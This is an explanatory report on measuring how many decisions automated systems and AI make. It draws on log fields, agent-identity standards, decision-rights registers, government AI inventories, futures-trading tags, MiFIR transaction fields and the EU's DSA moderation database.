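Labeling errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the hypothetical insurer's log, 800,000 decisions carried a "system" label and 200,000 carried an employee's user ID. Suppose software agents using employees' logins made 60,000 of the 200,000, and 60,000 of the "system" entries were staff decisions that the system posted overnight. The true automated share is still 80%, although 120,000 labels are wrong.

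If the insurer then gives its agents their own accounts but doesn't fix the nightly postings, the log will show 860,000 automated decisions. The measured share will rise to 86%, even though who makes the decisions hasn't changed. This partial improvement in record-keeping makes the total less accurate and creates a false trend. An analyst comparing two years should therefore check whether the company changed its accounts in between.

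Other records can resolve some of these cases. The claims system may show that Meyer saved a choice at 16:20 and that batch-pay only posted it. Login records may show which device or program opened a session. If a shared login has no such records, the analyst should label the actor as unknown and calculate the share twice, once counting all decisions by unknown actors as automated and once counting none of them. If the actor is unknown for 50,000 of a million decisions, the two results will differ by five percentage points.

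### Tracing an agent's action to a person

Since February 2026, NIST has been considering how companies could link agents' actions to people. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. The project would look at ways to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to specific users, and link each action to the agent that took it. It would also track the prompts and data that agents received.

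In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose standards to explore but do not specify a finished method. The candidates include OAuth, which gives software a digital token that permits a limited set of actions, and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities. Booth and colleagues also ask readers how to connect an agent's identity with a human's when a person must approve an action, how to make the agent's logs tamper-proof, and how to tie its actions to human authorization.

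The proposed scope omits some of the AI involvement that a measurement would have to cover. It concentrates on agents inside companies and excludes systems that use only a language model and its training data. If a clerk asks such a chatbot whether to refuse a claim and types its answer into the claims system, the project has no agent action to trace. The log will record the refusal under the clerk's user account, as it would any other refusal.

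The comment period closed on April 2. A conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the center has released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. It now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", while the concept paper uses "AI".

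NIST's August post drew on those comments and recommended giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* by Booth and three co-authors (2026), followed in October. The project page still lists the project as soliciting comments, so companies don't yet have the practice guide that Booth and colleagues planned as the final product.

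The Internet Engineering Task Force develops technical standards for the internet. Its working draft *Agent Operation Authorization* (March 2026) specifies a way for a person to verifiably delegate actions to an agent. The agent's token would carry the authorization and a verified link between the agent and the user. The framework is also meant to convey the original intent and the conditions for acting.

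Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF 127 meeting, which included an exploratory session on delegation and traceability. Flanagan also asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. An analyst estimating the automated share of decisions can link an agent to the person behind it using a code that stays the same across records, without knowing the person's name.

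Better delegation records would fix many misleading account names, but analysts could then easily mistake an agent's decisions for those of the person who authorized it. Suppose Meyer authorizes an agent on Monday to settle claims under $300, and it settles 400 of them by Friday. A complete delegation record would trace all 400 to Meyer, but they are still automated decisions because Meyer had no input into any of those cases. Meyer made one configuration decision on Monday, which contributed to the 400 later ones. To count correctly, an analyst needs to know both who authorized the agent and whether a person acted on each case.

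### The minimum fields

The log needs enough fields to apply the automated-share formula to each decision. Here is a minimum set, filled in for cases 1041 and 1042 with invented details:

| Field | Case 1041 | Case 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision ID | D-70118 | D-70119 |
| Case and decision point | 1041, pay or refuse | 1042, pay or refuse |
| Outcome | Pay | Refuse |
| Time of the choice | 3 March, 09:03 | 3 March, 14:37 |
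| Who or what chose the outcome | claims-model | kmeyer |
| Actor type | Statistical model | Person |
| Version of the rule, model or agent | 4.2 | Not applicable |
| Machine proposal | None | Refuse, from draft-model 1.7 |
| Human action on this case | None | kmeyer opened the file and accepted the proposal |
| Account that wrote the entry | svc-claims | kmeyer |
| Amount claimed | $240 | $1,900 |

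The decision ID prevents an analyst from counting duplicated events twice. The actor type separates AI decisions from those made by fixed rules. Regulators already require simpler human-or-machine labels in parts of trading and content moderation. The version matters because the same agent may decide differently after an update. The amount is needed only to weight decisions by money.

Separate fields for the actor and the account prevent the confusion over nightly jobs. If Meyer had chosen to pay a claim and batch-pay had posted the payment, the record would show both. The minimum set of fields leaves out the person who authorized an agent, because that information helps hold someone accountable but doesn't change whether a particular decision was automated.

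The human-action field should be "none" when nobody acted, because a blank could also mean that the software doesn't record approvals. When someone did act, the field should describe what they did, because "approved" could mean either a formal approval or a substantive review. Even an entry like "opened the file" is only partial evidence that Meyer examined it.

A company could add these fields to XES or OCEL 2.0 as extra attributes without waiting for a new standard. The software should fill in the actor type when the decision happens, using a maintained list of accounts and programs. This works only if each agent has its own credentials. If Meyer's agent still uses Meyer's login, the software will look up "kmeyer" and record a person as the actor.

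## Registers of who is allowed to decide

Even a log with all of these fields includes only decisions that passed through the software that produced it. Most large organizations also have written rules about who may decide what, and an analyst can compare those rules with the log. A decision-rights register is a document or database that lists which decisions each person, role or system may make.

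A common type of register is the delegation-of-authority table, in which a company's board passes its powers down the hierarchy with spending limits. A claims handler might be allowed to pay up to $5,000, a team leader up to $25,000 and a director up to $500,000. A responsibility matrix lists tasks and marks who does each one, who answers for the result, and whom to consult or inform. It is less useful for identifying who decides, because the person who answers for a payment may not be the one who chose to make it.

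### Laws that let a program decide

In government, a statute usually gives an official the power to decide. Some Australian statutes let a computer program use that power. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 allows the Secretary, who heads the responsible department, to arrange for programs to make decisions under social security law. The section treats each result as the Secretary's own decision. The Migration Act 1958 has a similar provision for some of the immigration minister's decisions. A legally correct record could therefore name the Secretary as the decision-maker for a benefit claim that no person considered.

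Without such a provision, it can be unclear whether a program's output is a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on a tax debt. A majority of the Federal Court judges held that the tax office had made no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A count of decisions based on outgoing letters would have included this letter, even though it was not legally a decision.

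In July 2023, the Australian royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients, recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. The Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on one in November 2024. From December 10, 2026, a separate change to the Privacy Act will require organizations covered by the act to disclose in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. These disclosures could help an analyst list kinds of decisions, but they won't include the number of decisions.

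### What an entry contains

Here is an invented entry from the hypothetical insurer's register:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refund a customer's premium |
| Authorized role or system | Refund Agent, version 3 or later |
| Limit | $5,000 per refund |
| Required review | A manager must approve any larger refund before payment |
| Fallback | The refunds team decides if the agent is unavailable or refers the case |
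| In force from | March 1, 2026 |

The fallback explains why employees sometimes decide small refunds, which would otherwise look like a breach of the rule. The start date prevents an analyst from judging February's refunds by a rule that began in March.

A register gives an analyst a list of decisions that should exist, including rare and important ones that no workflow system records. The insurer's delegation table, for example, probably covers the reinsurance and acquisition decisions that never pass through the claims system. The analyst can then look for those decisions in minutes, contracts and emails, and can also start from the list when drawing a sample.

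If the register lists a decision that never appears in the log, either nobody made it that year or somebody made it somewhere the log doesn't cover. If the log contains a kind of decision that isn't in the register, someone may be acting without authority, or the register may be out of date.

A register alone isn't enough to estimate the share, because it doesn't record how often each kind of decision is made. One entry might cover 300,000 refunds a year and another a single acquisition in ten years. If the insurer authorizes software to make 60 of the 100 kinds of decision on its list, its automated share could still be anywhere from near 0% to near 100%.

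### Checking a log against a rule

Conformance checking compares the behavior recorded in an event log with a process model or a set of rules. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti, 2015) describes a method for rules that combine the order of events with data and time limits. Unlike many process models, which forbid any path they don't include, these rules permit anything that doesn't break one of them. This suits a register, which restricts who may decide without prescribing every step.

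Suppose the rule is "refunds above 5,000 need a manager". An analyst could check it in four steps:

1. **Make the rule exact.** The wording doesn't specify whether the manager must approve before payment, or whether one approval can cover two refunds. The analyst might settle on this version: before every payment of a refund above $5,000, a manager must have approved that same refund.
2. **Find the events that trigger the rule.** Burattin and colleagues call these activations. Here they are payments above $5,000. A $300 refund satisfies the rule only "vacuously", meaning that it never triggers it.
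3. **Search each triggered case for the required event.** Starting from the payment, the software looks back for a manager's approval of the same refund. If it finds one, the activation is a fulfillment, and otherwise it is a violation.
4. **Set aside what the log can't settle.** The method sorts activations only into fulfillments and violations, so the analyst has to add a third group for unobservable cases.

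In the logical notation that Burattin and colleagues use, the rule would look roughly like this:

G( (pay ∧ amount > 5000) → O(approve ∧ role = manager ∧ same refund) )

G means "at every event in the case", the arrow means "requires", and O means "at this event or an earlier one".

Without the fourth step, missing data can hide violations or produce false ones. If the log lacks the refund's amount, a typical program will treat the test "amount > 5000" as false and leave the payment out of the check. If the log lacks the approver's role, the program will find no manager and report a violation.

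Suppose that the insurer checks 10,000 refunds, and its software requires somebody or something to approve each one before payment:

| Result | Refunds | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not triggered | 9,000 | The refund was $5,000 or less |
| Compliant | 800 | A manager's own account approved the refund |
| Violated | 50 | Only a clerk or the software approved it |
| Unobservable | 90 | Someone approved it through a shared login |
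| Unobservable | 60 | The amount is missing, and only a clerk or the software approved it |

Of the 850 large refunds that can be checked using the log, 50 (5.9%) broke the rule. If managers approved all 90 of the shared-login refunds and all 60 missing amounts were small, the true rate is 50 out of 940, or 5.3%. If managers approved none of the 90 and all 60 missing amounts were large, it is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Including the 9,000 small refunds would lower the apparent violation rate to 0.5%, so the analyst should leave out cases that never triggered the rule.

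Missing fields are a more serious problem than computing power, which is unlikely to be an obstacle. Burattin and colleagues tested their method on artificial logs of up to 5 million events, and its running time grows at worst with the square of a case's length.

Some of the violations are decisions that the register assigns to people but software made, so they affect the estimate of the automated share. The 800 compliant refunds are weaker evidence because the log doesn't show whether the managers examined them. The check also misses people who avoid the rule, such as a clerk who splits an $8,000 refund into two refunds of $4,000.

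### Formal and real authority

Even if every refund complied, the manager might not really be making the decisions. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analyzed this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) summarizes their distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

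In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, a boss has formal authority over which project to choose. The boss and a subordinate both try to find out which projects are good. The boss succeeds with probability E and then picks the boss's own favorite. If the boss fails but the subordinate succeeds, which the subordinate does with probability e, the boss accepts the subordinate's proposal. An uninformed choice could be disastrous, and the two want similar enough things for the proposal to be worth accepting. The subordinate's real authority is therefore

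(1 − E) × e

Suppose the boss is the insurer's manager and the subordinate is its refund agent. If the manager learns enough to form an independent view in 10% of cases and the agent finds a good answer in 90%, the agent has real authority in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and the manager has it in 10%. In the other 9%, neither knows enough and no refund goes out. The log shows the manager's approval on every payment, regardless of which of them had real authority.

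The model shows how a register could be accurate about who has the right to decide but misleading about who controls the decision. It gives no reason to think that 81% is typical. An analyst would need to estimate E from evidence of what managers do when they approve refunds.

Espinal Maya applies the distinction to AI confusingly, linking AI's superior information to formal authority and the worker's contextual judgment to real authority. In the original model, superior information gives real authority, so a well-informed AI would have real authority while the employee kept formal authority. Espinal Maya also describes a later model in which a firm may refuse to delegate to AI that performs better, because delegating would weaken employees' incentive to invest in judgment. So a company could have a good reason to name people in its register even where software would decide better.

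There isn't much evidence about how authority works in practice. In Espinal Maya's review of 120 papers on work and technology, only 14 had direct evidence on who holds decision authority.

### The US inventory

Several governments publish registers of the algorithms or AI systems they use. Each entry normally describes a tool or one of its uses, so the number of entries doesn't show how many decisions the tools make.

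US federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI use cases. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 entries in the 2025 inventory, an increase of 105% since 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives the increase as 69%. The two evidently use different totals for 2024, since Government Executive's is 1,757 and the Brookings percentage implies about 2,130. They also give different numbers of participating agencies, 56 in one and 41 in the other.

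Neither percentage measures growth in AI decisions. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman attributed this to more comprehensive reporting rather than a major change in use. About 9% of all entries are for uses that agencies have retired. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries with deployment information were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

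The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the questions that agencies answer about their AI tools. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) covers each tool's purpose, outputs, supplier and data, but not how many decisions it makes or whether a person takes part in them. For uses that could affect people's rights or safety, OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to report whether the AI could take a significant decision or action "without direct human involvement". The answers would have shown whether the AI could act this way, but not how often it did, and OMB dropped the question in 2025.

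Agencies still have to identify "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. They identified 445 in 2025. This test is close to asking whether the AI really makes the decision, but agencies apply it to themselves. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 uses that had lost their high-risk label, more than half of them because the agency said AI was not the principal basis. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that whether AI is the principal basis "can be really hard to tell", and that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process.

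The inventory also leaves out much automation. OMB's 2024 guidance excluded software that follows only rules written by people, so a program applying fixed rules to millions of benefit claims did not have to be listed. In 2025 agencies could report common commercial uses collectively, including drafting documents and summarizing long reports, though these uses may well influence decisions. The public inventory excludes the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report on the Defense Department by Congress's audit agency, gives the department's own count as 378 use cases.

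Audits have found gaps in what agencies do report. Another report with the same main title, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examined the tax agency's inventory as of June 2025, which had 126 active entries, 65 of them not public. GAO found quality problems in 62 entries. The inventory also omitted some AI, including contractors' tools for building criminal cases. It left out the AI that the contractor ID.me used to check taxpayers' identities because officials didn't know ID.me was using AI.

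The tax agency's inventory listed three uses of the same tool as one entry. The tool was first used to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later began using it. GAO wanted separate entries, but the tax agency disagreed because the uses had a similar goal. The number of use cases, like the number of decisions, therefore depends on what an agency counts as one.

Some agencies have reported nothing in some years. The Small Business Administration published no inventories from 2021 through 2024 and released its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

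### Registers in the UK, the Netherlands and Canada

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has more useful questions. A specification for it, *Algorithmic transparency data standard*, has a field for how often officials use a tool, with the number of decisions per month as an example. Another field records the type of model, such as an expert system or a neural network, so an analyst could separate some systems with fixed rules from learned models. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation describes another part of the standard's template, which covers the wider decision process and human oversight.

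If a record showed that a tool handled 20,000 applications a month and that officials reviewed the 15% it proposed to refuse, an analyst could estimate that the tool decided the other 17,000 automatically. The analyst still couldn't calculate the department's automated share, because the record wouldn't include applications that officials decided without the tool, and those belong in the denominator.

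The government's website had only 125 records in March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier (Global Government Forum, *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*, 2026). An undated count in Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* lists 136 records from 73 public bodies. Central departments and certain bodies attached to them must publish records. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website, departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified as of March that year. But the target didn't cover their associated bodies, and the responsible department told a parliamentary committee that it knew some expected cases were missing.

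The Dutch government's algorithm register, which opened in December 2022, has a field for human intervention but none for the number of decisions. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government organizations had told it about 433 AI systems, of which only about 5% were in the register. A count based on the register at the time would have missed nearly all of those systems, though the 5% figure is two years old and covers only AI.

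Canada's federal government requires its agencies to publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire whose answers place the system at one of four impact levels. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. A published level therefore shows the least human involvement the rules allow, but not how many decisions the system makes or whether an agency follows the rule.

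### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logs and registration for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used to assess credit applications, screen job candidates or determine eligibility for public benefits. These duties were to apply to such uses from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028.

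Under the act, developers must design high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes and monitor how the systems operate. Developers and the organizations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, so an analyst counting a full year's decisions can't rely on the legal minimum.

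For most systems, the act doesn't specify which fields the log must contain. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, is an exception. Its logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. A bank could probably meet the general logging duty for a credit model without recording whether an employee approved each loan.

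The registration duty will create an EU database of high-risk systems. Developers must register most systems intended for the listed uses before putting them on the market, and public authorities must also register their use of these systems. Entries for policing, migration and border control will go into a non-public section. Registrants must provide details such as a system's purpose and status, but they don't have to report how many decisions it makes. Private companies don't have to register their use of a system that someone else developed, so the database could list a credit model without showing which banks use it.

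## Human-or-machine labels required in trading and content moderation

Public registers describe AI systems but rarely count their decisions. Rules in trading and content moderation, however, require organizations to label individual decisions as human or automated. Traders label orders and securities transactions, and online platforms label each removal or restriction of a post, advertisement or product listing. These labels cover billions of decisions a year, so they show how well labeling works at scale. The results are mixed, mainly because the labels refer to different steps of a decision and some rules leave key terms undefined.

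### The tag on futures orders

CME Group runs four US futures exchanges on a shared electronic platform called Globex. Every Globex order has a field, Tag 1028, marked "Y" for a manual order or "N" for an automated one. According to CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2019), firms have had to fill in the field since June 2011, and it became a regulatory requirement in January 2020.

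An order is manual only if a person enters it directly, typically with a keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole order goes to the exchange at once. It is automated if software generates it or manages how it reaches the exchange. An execution algorithm is a program that chooses when to send an order and how to split it. A person who types an order into one must therefore label the resulting orders as automated ("N").

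The manual-or-automated tag records how an order reached the exchange, so the automated share of orders could be higher or lower than the share of trades that software chose to make. If a fund manager decides to buy 1,000 corn contracts and an execution algorithm sends 200 orders for five contracts each, all 200 orders are tagged automated, although a person made the only decision about whether to buy. If a model recommends a trade and a clerk types it in unchanged, the order is tagged manual.

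CME's rule handles mixed cases well. A trader who enters one order by hand and uses software to generate the orders that balance it must label the manual order "Y" and the others "N". Each manual order must also carry the ID of the person who entered it. A team that runs an automated system can share an ID, but only for automated orders. This prevents much of the confusion that shared logins cause in other logs.

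### Automated shares in futures, 2014 to 2018

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets. Two of its researchers, Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, used CME's transaction data to divide trading volume into automated, manual and non-electronic. They compared the two years to October 2016 with the two years to October 2018, and their charts go back to November 2012. Here are their figures for six products, as percentages of the contracts traded. The last column adds together their figures for trades with one and two automated sides:

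| Product | Automated share, 2014–16 | Automated share, 2016–18 | Both sides automated, 2016–18 | At least one side automated, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 45.7 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 75.9 |
| Live cattle | 46.1 | 60.4 | 37.0 | 83.7 |
| Crude oil | 60.4 | 69.4 | 49.9 | 88.9 |
| E-mini S&P 500 (US shares) | 70.3 | 72.9 | 55.3 | 90.4 |
| E-mini Nasdaq 100 (US shares) | 77.1 | 74.0 | 54.4 | 93.5 |
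| Japanese yen | 87.1 | 88.6 | 80.0 | 97.1 |

Every trade has a buyer and a seller, and either side can be automated. The automated share counts each side separately, so it equals the percentage of trades with two automated sides plus half the percentage with one. For corn, that is 29.0 + 46.9 ÷ 2, or about 52.5%. The same labels also give two other correct figures for corn, 29% for trades with no manual order entry on either side and 76% for trades with automation on at least one side.

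The Nasdaq contract was the only one of the 19 products in the study whose automated share fell. Its total volume rose from 134 million contracts to 176 million, so automated trading still grew, but manual trading grew faster.

The shares also depend on which accounts are counted. Haynes and Roberts class an account as large on any day when it makes up at least 0.5% of a product's volume. The E-mini S&P 500 had 424 accounts that were large on at least one day in 2016–18. Their trading on the days they were large made up 56.5% of all volume, and 93% of that trading was automated. About 116,000 small accounts made up most of the rest, and only 47% of their volume was automated. The overall figure of 72.9% is therefore a poor guide to how a typical account traded.

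The automated share also varies by type of trade. In the same product, 77% of volume in ordinary trades was automated, compared with 32% in spread trades, which combine several expiration dates or products. Manual trading also rises whenever contracts approach expiration and traders move their positions to a later date. An analyst who compared one of these periods with a quiet month could mistake this regular cycle for a decline in automation.

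Software reacts faster than people, so if the labels are accurate, automated orders should dominate the fastest trades. They did in the E-mini S&P 500, where they made up about 95% of the volume from resting orders matched within a tenth of a second. Some manual orders should also appear in this group, because a fast program can trade against an order that a person has just entered. This pattern makes wholesale mislabeling unlikely, but it doesn't show who chose to trade.

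Another CFTC study from the same period seems to give higher figures. Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated* reports that automation accounted for at least 70% of trades in seven of eight markets, all except livestock. Haynes and Roberts put grain and oilseed futures at 55.2%. The figures may differ because Gizmodo describes shares of trades, while Haynes and Roberts counted contracts. If automated trades tend to be smaller, counting trades will give a higher automated share than counting contracts.

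There doesn't appear to be a later CFTC update with comparable shares, so these figures can't show how AI has changed futures trading since 2018. They also don't show how much of the trading was by AI at the time, because "N" covers a simple timer as well as a learned model.

### Two decision-makers in European securities reports

Under an EU law called MiFIR, investment firms must report each transaction to regulators. The reporting standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), has applied since January 2018. Firms use field 57 to identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision, and field 59 to identify the person or algorithm that determined how the trade was executed, for example by choosing the trading venue.

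The table compares these fields with Tag 1028 for four invented trades, supposing that both sets of rules applied:

| Trade | Field 57: investment decision | Field 59: execution | Tag 1028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A portfolio manager decides to buy, and an algorithm splits up the order | Manager | Algorithm | N |
| A program chooses its own trades and sends the orders | Algorithm | Algorithm | N |
| A model selects a trade, and a trader enters it unchanged | Model or trader, as the firm judges | Trader | Y |
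| A client orders a purchase, and a broker enters it by hand | Blank | Broker | Y |

Tag 1028 gives the first two trades the same label, although only the second involves an automated choice to trade. Field 57 distinguishes them because it is blank for the client's purchase. It covers only trades that a firm makes for itself or for a client who has given it discretion to invest, so an automated share calculated from field 57 would leave out trades that clients chose themselves.

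Each field allows only one decision-maker. If a person and an algorithm both contribute to the execution, the firm names whichever is primarily responsible, using criteria it has set in advance. For the investment decision, the standard gives a similar rule for several people but not for a person working with an algorithm. Two firms with the same division of labor could therefore name different decision-makers. A firm could also change its automated share by changing its criteria, even if its staff and software worked as before.

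Allowing only one name suits the rule's purpose, which is to help regulators trace market abuse to the person or algorithm responsible. It works less well for measuring decisions that involve both. If a manager approves a trade that a model proposed and the firm names the manager, the report contains no record of the model.

The fields have one advantage over Tag 1028. A firm must give each algorithm an identifier unique to its code or trading strategy and use it consistently. An analyst with a list of which identifiers belong to learned models and which to fixed rules could calculate the AI share as well as the automated share. Outsiders can't do this because the reports go to regulators and are not public.

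### Whether the reforms keep these fields

The UK is keeping the distinction between people and algorithms. FCA's *PS26/15* (2026), which sets out the UK financial regulator's final rules, cuts the number of reporting fields from 65 to 52, effective April 3, 2028. The regulator had considered a larger change for reports submitted by trading venues. According to Katten's *Improving UK Transaction Reporting*, it proposed that these reports no longer include details of the people who made investment and execution decisions, because the requirement caused frequent errors and discouraged some firms from participating.

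Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) reports that the final rules will instead let venues enter a new code, NPEX, in both decision-maker fields. The venue doesn't have to identify the person who made the decision, but the code still shows that it was a person, which is enough to calculate the automated share.

Other parts of the UK reform will make it harder to compare the automated share of trading before and after the change. The new rules remove foreign exchange derivatives from the reports, along with 7 million financial instruments that trade only on EU venues. On CME in 2016–18, foreign exchange futures were the most automated major product group, with 84.4% of volume automated. If UK foreign exchange derivatives are also more automated than other trades, removing them will lower the measured automated share even if nobody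 trades differently.

The EU's plans are less settled. MiFIR itself requires firms to identify the people and algorithms responsible for both decisions, according to *Article 26 Obligation to report transactions* from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. Removing the requirement would therefore take a change in the law. ESMA does want the law changed, but for other reasons. Its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (July 2026) recommends merging three reporting systems so that firms report each transaction once. Whether the two fields survive in their current form will depend on the merged system's templates, which don't exist yet.

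In the meantime, ESMA proposes giving lower priority to a limited list of optional fields. Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* explains that national regulators would be discouraged from acting against firms that fill in these fields incorrectly. If either decision-maker field were on the list, firms would still have to include it but would have less reason to report it accurately.

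### Fully automated decisions in the DSA database

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies when an online platform removes or restricts content because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. The platform must give the user a statement of reasons and send the statement to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. In early September 2026, the database listed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over the previous six months. Platforms had labeled 43% of the decisions fully automated.

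The 43% is a share of restrictions, not of all moderation decisions. Platforms don't submit a statement when software scans a post and leaves it up, or when an employee examines a complaint and rejects it. Software probably scans far more posts than people review, so counting every decision to leave content up could raise the automated share a great deal.

The total also depends heavily on which platforms submit the most statements. The eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted about 630 million in the second half of 2025. If they submitted a similar number in the six months to September 2026, they accounted for only about a sixth of the total. Shopping sites probably account for much of the rest, because two of the three most common violations in the database were unsafe or prohibited products and missing or wrong consumer information.

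Suppose one marketplace submitted 1.5 billion of the 3.8 billion statements, and 43% of all statements were labeled fully automated. The share for the other 366 platforms would be 6% if the marketplace labeled all of its statements fully automated, and 71% if it labeled none of them that way.

Relabeling decisions can have a similar effect. If a marketplace with a billion fully automated statements started labeling the same decisions partially automated, the headline figure would fall from 43% to 17%. An analyst should therefore calculate each platform's share before looking at the total.

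### How eight platforms used the labels

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) tested the labels against the platforms' own transparency reports. They collected all 630.27 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the reports for the same period, which should describe the same moderation. These reports were the first to use standard templates from the European Commission.

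Each statement has separate labels for whether software detected the content and whether it made the decision. The decision can be fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The five platforms with the clearest patterns used these options very differently:

| Platform | Statements (millions) | Label on the decisions | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.06 | None fully automated | Its own report describes extensive automation |
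| TikTok | 169.25 | 91% fully automated | Its own report gives a fairly similar share |
| Pinterest | 169.07 | 99% partially automated | Its own report gives a very high level of full automation |
| Instagram | 53.17 | None fully automated | Its own report describes extensive automation |
| X | 0.22 | Nearly all not automated | It acted on nearly all the content on the day it appeared |

Earlier studies had already found that the labels contradicted the reports of Facebook, Instagram and X, so standard templates did not solve the problem. The comparison shows that readers can't assume the database labels are accurate, even when a platform submits them promptly and in the correct format. It can't show whether the labels or the reports are right, because the platforms write both.

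For Facebook, the disagreement may be mostly about terminology. Trujillo and colleagues combined the fully and partially automated statements for moderation that Facebook began on its own initiative. Their combined share was close to the share that Facebook's report described as solely automated. Facebook may therefore be using "partially automated" in the database for much of what its report calls solely automated.

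Combining the labels did not help for Pinterest, LinkedIn or YouTube, which all reported far more automation in their reports than in their statements. For YouTube advertisements, the two sources give nearly the same number of actions, 48.98 million and 48.25 million, but very different automated shares. The difference is 1.5 on Cohen's h, a scale from 0 to about 3.14, which is about as large as the gap between 16% and 84%. YouTube seems to have counted the same actions in both sources but labeled them by different standards.

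Another reason to doubt X's labels is that X reported in its statements that it handled practically every case without automation on the day the content was created. A person can remove one post within a day, but it is much less likely that staff did so for nearly all of some 220,000 items without help from software. X may instead have filled in the dates incorrectly, which would also make its labels less trustworthy.

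Even perfect labels on X's statements would reveal little about how X moderates, because X submits statements only about illegal content. Its own report lists 20.87 million actions that it took on its own initiative for breaches of its rules, and none of them are in the database. YouTube's report lists 29.95 million such actions on users' content, but the database has only about 170,000, so YouTube's labels there mostly describe its handling of advertisements.

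Late submissions also make month-to-month changes harder to track. The median delay between a decision and its statement was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X, and TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days. Analysts should therefore group statements by decision date and allow time for late ones to arrive.

Trujillo and colleagues rated each platform's data from 1 to 5. X got the lowest possible score for its database statements but tied for the highest score for its report. The researchers suggest that separate teams prepare the statements and the report. If so, the estimated share of a platform's decisions that are automated could depend on which team's data an analyst uses.

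### The definitions behind the disagreements

Much of the disagreement is about what "partially automated" means. Suppose a moderator removes one image for breaking a platform's rules, and software then finds and removes 10,000 copies. One platform might label those 10,000 removals fully automated because nobody looked at the copies, while another might label them partially automated because a person judged the original. The fully automated share of removals would be almost 100% under the first labeling and zero under the second.

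All 10,000 removals count as automated under the definition used for the insurer's claims. A process like this could explain Pinterest's labels, though Trujillo and colleagues don't establish what Pinterest's staff and software did. They report a median of 372 days between the content's creation and Pinterest's decision, which would fit a system that searches old posts for copies.

Platforms could also apply the label to different steps. Software may find a post, a person may decide that it breaks the rules, and software may then hide it. A platform labeling only the decision would call this not automated, while one labeling the whole process would call it partially automated. The database has a separate label for detection, which helps, but none for carrying out the decision. In trading, field 59 and Tag 1028 both record execution separately.

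Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions of solely, partially and non-automated moderation. CME's rule shows how this can work. Its definition leaves out the choice to trade, but it gives specific instructions for the most confusing cases, such as a typed order that goes through an algorithm. Firms that follow these instructions should label the same kind of order in the same way. The instructions are clear, but the accuracy of the labels is less certain because nobody has compared Tag 1028 with a second set of reports, as Trujillo and colleagues did with the DSA data.

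Until platforms define "automated" the same way, the DSA labels can support only a range for the automated share. TikTok's fully automated statements alone make up 24% of the 630 million. Counting Pinterest's partially automated statements as automated would raise the figure to 51%. Facebook and Instagram submitted another 38%, and an unknown part of those might also count as automated.

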